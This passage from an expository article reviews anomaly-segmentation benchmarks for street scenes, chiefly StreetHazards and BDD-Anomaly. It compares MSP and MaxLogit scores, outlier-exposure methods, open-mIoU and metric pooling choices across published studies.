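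A more general version of the argument does apply to CAOS. MSP can be low because a pixel is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, and a street scene can be ambiguous without many classes. Building, wall and fence resemble one another, as do road and street lines, and distant objects are blurred. Pixels are also hard to classify where two objects meet, which happens all over the image.

### False alarms at object borders

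The false alarms are easiest to see at the borders between objects. In the example images from both papers, MSP produces bright outlines around ordinary cars, poles and buildings. The 2019 paper explains that the class probabilities change smoothly from one object to the next, so confidence is low in between. The 2022 paper finds that MaxLogit has the same problem, but less severely.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they call a "hand-off" between classes. As the network moves from road to building, the building logit may rise before the road logit falls. The highest probability then dips at the border while the highest logit stays the same. Whether this happens depends on how the logits cross:

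| | Road and building logits on the road | At the border | On the building | Highest probability at the border | Highest logit at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hand-off | 10 and 2 | 10 and 10 | 2 and 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Without a hand-off | 10 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 10 | 0.50 | 6 |

MSP gives the same false alarm in both cases, while MaxLogit avoids it only in the hand-off case. MaxLogit still outlines some objects in the published images, so both cases probably occur in real networks.

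The only evidence for the hand-off is a few pictures, and the paper does not measure how many of the avoided false alarms lie near borders. If all 96,000 pixels in the BDD-Anomaly example lay in a band 10 pixels wide along the borders, the band would be 9,600 pixels long, or seven and a half times the width of the image. A crowded street might have that much border, so the explanation is possible, but the band would have to follow nearly every outline in the picture.

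Attempts to remove border errors directly have had limited success. The 2019 paper mentions an earlier fix by Matt Angus that barely improved the scores. Jung and colleagues replaced the scores near borders with those of neighbouring pixels farther from the border, then smoothed the result. These two steps worsened FPR95 by 2.6 points when applied to plain MaxLogit on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. They think this is because logits from different classes are on different scales, so averaging them combines values that aren't comparable.

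### Why a low logit should mean an unfamiliar object

MaxLogit relies on the overall level of the logits, which the usual training loss does not fix because it depends only on the class probabilities. A network could give the unfamiliar pixel in the first example logits of 11, 8 and 8 instead of 3, 0 and 0. The class probabilities would be the same, but MaxLogit would rank the pixel as more familiar than the masonry.

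In practice, the average of the logits tends to stay near zero. Networks normally start with small weights, and the gradient that Liu and colleagues write out shows that a training step pushes the correct logit up and the others down by the same total amount, so training does not directly move the average. A high top logit therefore means strong evidence for one class over the others. If each pixel's logits in the first example are shifted to average zero, the top logit is still higher for the masonry (3.3) than for the unfamiliar object (2), although the gap narrows.

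That evidence comes from features the network has learned to detect, such as wheels, windows or brickwork, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. An unfamiliar object should activate fewer of these features, which keeps all its logits low. On this account, MaxLogit detects the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself. A pedestrian half hidden behind a van could cause a false alarm, and a strange object with wheels and windows could be mistaken for a vehicle.

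### One threshold for every class

Even among familiar objects, the typical top logit differs from class to class. Jung and colleagues found that unexpected objects misclassified as road can have higher top logits than real trains correctly classified as trains. A single threshold then flags the trains before it catches the objects on the road. Their remedy is to standardise the top logit, using the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of top logits in the training images for the predicted class $c$:

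$$\text{SML} = \frac{z_{\max} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The anomaly score is the negative of this number. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, standardising cut FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%. Suppressing the borders afterwards, which had not helped plain MaxLogit, lowered it to 14.6%. In that test, the classes' uneven scales caused far more of MaxLogit's false alarms than the borders did.

Guarrera and colleagues found the same unevenness in image classifiers and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for it by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy score. Hendrycks and colleagues made no adjustment for class on CAOS, so their MaxLogit results show how well the raw logits perform.

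## What later studies found with the benchmark

Other teams have since run MaxLogit on their own networks. It nearly always beats MSP on AUPR, but its advantage on FPR95 depends on the network and the dataset.

*DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) compared MaxLogit and MSP on StreetHazards using a DenseNet, a common type of convolutional network. MaxLogit had an AUPR of 11.6% against 7.5% for MSP, and an FPR95 of 22.5% against 27.9%. The paper also tested both scores on Lost and Found at different distances from the camera. Out to 50 metres, MaxLogit's AUPR stayed between about 70% and 78%, while MSP's never rose above 34%.

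In *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022) ran tests on StreetHazards and the later version of BDD-Anomaly. Their results for two convolutional networks (DeepLabV3 and PSPNet) and a transformer (Lawin) are below, in percent.

| Network | Score | StreetHazards AUPR | FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | MSP | 9.1 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 22.5 |
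| DeepLabV3 | MaxLogit | 13.6 | 23.3 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| PSPNet | MSP | 9.7 | 22.0 | 6.8 | 23.6 |
| PSPNet | MaxLogit | 13.4 | 27.7 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Lawin | MSP | 14.8 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| Lawin | MaxLogit | 21.1 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 24.3 |

In the results from Galesso and colleagues, MaxLogit has a higher AUPR than MSP in all six comparisons. MaxLogit also has the better FPR95 for the convolutional networks on BDD-Anomaly and the transformer on StreetHazards. MSP has the better FPR95 in the other three comparisons, although Galesso and colleagues write that MaxLogit consistently outperforms it. Entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, gave the best results on both metrics for Lawin on BDD-Anomaly.

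A few objects that a network confidently mistakes for something familiar can determine its FPR95. Galesso and colleagues show a StreetHazards image with a large foreign object that their network confidently labels as a car. Five separately trained networks mostly agreed about the object, so comparing their predictions hardly helped. Their method adds several outputs to one network, each based on a different amount of the surrounding scene, and averages them. It cut FPR95 on StreetHazards from 23.3% to 17.6% when used with MaxLogit on DeepLabV3.

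Shoeb and colleagues tested MaxLogit on other road datasets using DINOv2, a large image encoder trained on unlabelled images. On a cleaned version of Lost and Found, MaxLogit had an AUPR of 60.2%, compared with 36.9% for entropy. On the road-obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, both had an AUPR of 42.7%. These results show that MaxLogit still works on a modern network. They did not run MSP on this encoder, so the results don't show how much MaxLogit gains over MSP there.

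### StreetHazards scores from 2020 to 2023

Most later teams used StreetHazards to test new detectors. In 2020, Yingda Xia and colleagues reached an AUPR of 9.3% with SynthCP, which redraws the street from the network's predicted labels and compares the result with the original image. If the network labels a sofa as road, the redrawn image shows road where the sofa was, and the difference reveals the error. Grcić and colleagues found that redrawing takes more than 20 times the computation of an ordinary segmentation network. In 2021, Jun Cen and colleagues reached 14.7% with deep metric learning (DML), which trains a network to represent pixels of the same class similarly.

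Bevandić and colleagues used outlier exposure, which the two methods above did not. This means training a detector with extra images of objects outside the training classes. They pasted patches of ImageNet photographs into street scenes and trained a second output, or head, to tell the patches from the street. AUPR rose to 19.7%, but FPR95 was 56.2%, partly because the head detected small objects poorly. Multiplying the head's output by one minus the highest class probability cut FPR95 to 30.9% and lowered AUPR by only about a point.

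DenseHybrid, the method that gave the paper by Grcić and colleagues its name, combines an outlier head with the energy score $E$:

$$s = E + \log P(\text{outlier})$$

The pasted objects come from ADE20k, a collection of labelled everyday scenes. Training teaches the head to recognise them and lowers the network's logits on them, which raises $E$. The head and the energy score tend to fail in different places. The head can miss objects unlike those it was trained on, while the energy score can mark some strange objects as familiar. Together they reached an AUPR of 30.2% and an FPR95 of 13.0%.

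Two later methods used objects from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) introduced RPL, which freezes the segmentation network and trains an added block to make the network uncertain about unfamiliar regions. *Mask2Anomaly* (2023) uses a network that classifies whole regions instead of separate pixels.

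| Method | Year | Source of outliers | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCP | 2020 | none | 9.3 | 28.4 |
| DML | 2021 | none | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| Outlier head | 2021 | ImageNet | 19.7 | 56.2 |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | ADE20k | 30.2 | 13.0 |
| RPL | 2022 | COCO | 31.2 | 8.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | COCO | 58.1 | 14.9 |

AUPR rose sixfold in three years, partly because segmentation networks improved. Plain MaxLogit on the Lawin transformer scored 21.1% without outlier images, higher than the outlier head that Bevandić and colleagues trained on over half a million ImageNet photographs. Mask2Anomaly also used a transformer, while DenseHybrid and RPL used a DenseNet.

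The RPL experiment gives cleaner evidence that training on outliers helps, because the segmentation network stayed the same. Scoring pixels by that network's energy gave an AUPR of 16.7% and an FPR95 of 15.6%. Adding the trained block raised the AUPR to 31.2% and lowered the FPR95 to 8.2%.

### Had the detectors already seen the test objects?

Outlier exposure can undermine a basic aim of CAOS, that every anomalous object should be new to the detector. The StreetHazards anomalies include whales, pirate ships and bassoons, which are also ImageNet categories, and dogs, sheep and sofas, which are also COCO categories. Bevandić and colleagues chose their outliers without regard to the test, so they had no reason to remove the shared types. The RPL team filtered COCO, but only to remove classes that Cityscapes contains.

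The overlap is only in types of object, because the extra images are photographs and the test objects are rendered models. Bevandić and colleagues call this difference a strong domain shift. A detector that has learned from photographs of sheep must still recognise a computer-generated one. It may also have learned something more general, such as what an object looks like when it is not part of a street. Shoeb and colleagues accept this as a possible justification for outlier exposure, but they worry that detectors overfit to the examples they see, and they note that few researchers have studied how the choice of outliers affects results.

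The choice of images can matter a good deal. *Mask2Anomaly* reports training DenseHybrid twice, each time on a different random set of 300 COCO images. DenseHybrid's AUPR on RoadObstacle21 was 66.9% with one set and 79.6% with the other. Mask2Anomaly's AUPR varied much less, at 92.9% and 92.3%.

Some researchers avoid real outlier images. In 2020, Grcić and colleagues trained a second network to generate artificial outliers, so that no particular collection of photographs would bias the detector. This method reached an AUPR of 12.7% on StreetHazards. *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) used generated outliers with a smaller network, and a version of DenseHybrid trained on them did worse than one trained on ADE20k objects. Real images might work better because they include the test's object types, or because they are more varied. Retraining without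 the shared types would help separate the two explanations.

### Open-mIoU: what false alarms do to the segmentation

AUPR and FPR95 measure the detector alone. Grcić and colleagues introduced open-mIoU to measure how much its mistakes damage the segmentation of everything else. It extends intersection over union (IoU), the standard accuracy score for segmentation. For class $k$,

$$\text{IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

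Here $TP_k$ counts the pixels of the class that the network labels correctly, $FP_k$ counts the pixels it wrongly assigns to the class, and $FN_k$ counts the pixels of the class that it labels as something else. The average IoU over all classes is the mean IoU, or mIoU.

To compute open-mIoU, researchers set the detector's threshold at 95% recall and relabel every flagged pixel as "anomaly". A flagged road pixel counts as a false negative for road. If the detector misses part of a sofa and the network labels it road, those pixels count as false positives for road. The average covers only the known classes, so a perfect detector would leave the mIoU unchanged.

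Suppose an image has 1,000 road pixels. The network labels 900 of them correctly and also labels 50 other ordinary pixels as road, so the IoU for road is 900/1,050, or 86%. A detector then flags 130 of the correctly labelled road pixels and misses 20 pixels of a sofa that the network has labelled road. The open IoU is 770/1,070, or 72%.

The calculation needs test images that contain anomalies and also have a class label for every ordinary pixel. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan label pixels only as anomalous or ordinary. In StreetHazards, the simulator supplies the full labels with little effort, and in 2022 Grcić and colleagues considered it the only suitable dataset. BDD-Anomaly also seems to qualify, since its photographs come with BDD100K's class labels, but Grcić and colleagues did not use it.

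Grcić and colleagues set the threshold on one of the two StreetHazards test towns and measured open-mIoU on the other, then swapped the towns and averaged the two results, weighted by number of images. The table compares open-mIoU with ordinary mIoU, which leaves out the anomalous pixels.

| Method | FPR95 | Ordinary mIoU | Open-mIoU | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.9 | 65.0 | 35.1 | 29.9 |
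| MaxLogit | 22.5 | 65.0 | 41.2 | 23.8 |
| Outlier head | 56.2 | 66.6 | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| DenseHybrid | 13.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 17.2 |
| RPL | 8.2 | 65.0 | about 56.9 | 8.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.9 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 12.5 |

The RPL paper reports 58.1 for the first town and 54.4 for the second, but no overall figure. The unweighted average is 56.3. The other methods' results imply that about two-thirds of the images come from the first town, which would make RPL's weighted average about 56.9.

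DenseHybrid had the best open-mIoU in the 2022 comparison, but it still lost more than a quarter of its closed-world segmentation accuracy. Grcić and colleagues concluded that even the best detectors were not good enough to match closed-world performance. The outlier head has a lower open-mIoU than MaxLogit despite its much higher AUPR, because it flags more than half of the ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

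Mask2Anomaly has the highest open-mIoU, but mainly because its underlying segmentation is much better. RPL loses fewer points. Mask2Anomaly is therefore the better choice as a complete system, and RPL is the better choice as a detector to add to an existing network.

### One score per image or one for the whole dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues computed each metric per image and averaged the scores. Bevandić and colleagues instead pooled the pixels of all images and computed each metric once. They argue that averaging may overstate a detector's performance because errors in one image cannot affect the score of another.

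A detector might, for example, give higher scores to everything at night. Here are two tiny images with four pixels each:

| | Anomalous pixel | Ordinary pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Night | 9 | 8, 7, 6 |

In each image the anomalous pixel scores highest, so both images get a perfect result. Pooling puts the three ordinary night pixels above the anomalous day pixel:

| | Average of the two images | Pooled pixels |
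|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 100% | 75% |
| AUPR | 100% | 70% |
| FPR95 | 0% | 50% |

A car with one fixed threshold would face the same problem as an evaluation that pools images, because a threshold that catches the anomaly by day would flag the whole image at night. Shoeb and colleagues also pool images, to reduce the influence of variation between them.

With pooling, a few images may dominate the result, because one large object near the camera can contribute more anomalous pixels than dozens of distant ones. Averaging gives every image the same weight, but it can produce a lower AUPR than pooling because images with tiny anomalies tend to have very low AUPRs.

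The choice seems to matter little on StreetHazards, where Bevandić and colleagues computed the scores both ways and got similar results. They did not repeat the check on BDD-Anomaly, where real changes in weather and light might make scores vary more from image to image.

Two other differences affect comparisons with the original results. Bevandić and colleagues left out pixels without a usable label, which Hendrycks and colleagues had included. Such pixels can cause many false alarms. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, for example, the Bevandić team's detector flagged parts of the camera car, which the labels mark as pixels to ignore. The team also shrank the prediction maps by a factor of ten before scoring. That makes it easier to rank the nearly 1.4 billion pixels in the StreetHazards test set, but thin or distant objects may lose most of their pixels.

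Even the simplest baseline, MSP, gets different scores in different papers. On StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUPR of 6.6% for it, Bevandić's team 7.3%, *DenseHybrid* 7.5% and Galesso's team between 9.1% and 14.8%. On a Lawin transformer, MSP scores at least as high as DML, whose 14.7% looked like a clear advance in 2021. A new method's score therefore means little unless the same team also ran a baseline on the same network.

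### What researchers use now

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) lists StreetHazards among the widely used benchmarks for anomaly segmentation, but many recent studies of road scenes test their methods on other datasets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reports results on Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and Road Anomaly, and Reichard and colleagues use the last two. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, analyses Lost and Found, Fishyscapes, Road Anomaly and RoadAnomaly21 but not StreetHazards.

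Convenience probably explains part of this. A team can train one network on Cityscapes and test it on several of these datasets, whereas each half of CAOS needs a network trained on its own classes. As a result, researchers can overlook what StreetHazards offers. Shoeb and colleagues, for example, regret the absence of benchmarks that label both known and unknown classes, but StreetHazards labels both, which made it suitable for open-mIoU.

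Newer benchmarks also pose questions that CAOS does not. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, used four of them:

- SegmentMeIfYouCan, for finding anomalous pixels in real photographs.
- OoDIS, which tests whether a detector can separate one unfamiliar object from the next.
- PANIC, which also asks a system to sort unfamiliar objects into new categories.
- ISSU, a road-scene benchmark for both anomaly segmentation and open-set segmentation, in which a system must also label the known classes.

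SegmentMeIfYouCan scores whole objects as well as pixels, and the two kinds of score can give different results. In the test by Shoeb and colleagues, MaxLogit and entropy tied on pixel AUPR for road obstacles. But MaxLogit scored 21.9% and entropy 15.0% on an object-level F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections.

Other datasets add new conditions or sensors. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* introduces ComsAmy, which combines varied weather, complicated traffic scenes and many kinds of anomaly. Spotting the Unexpected (STU), from 2025, moves the task from flat images to three-dimensional scenes.

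*DriveOSS* (2026) also works in three dimensions. Its 12,661 labelled frames come from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its experiments compare using lidar alone with using lidar and cameras together. It has 19 known classes and scores them with open-mIoU, which Grcić and colleagues first applied to StreetHazards.
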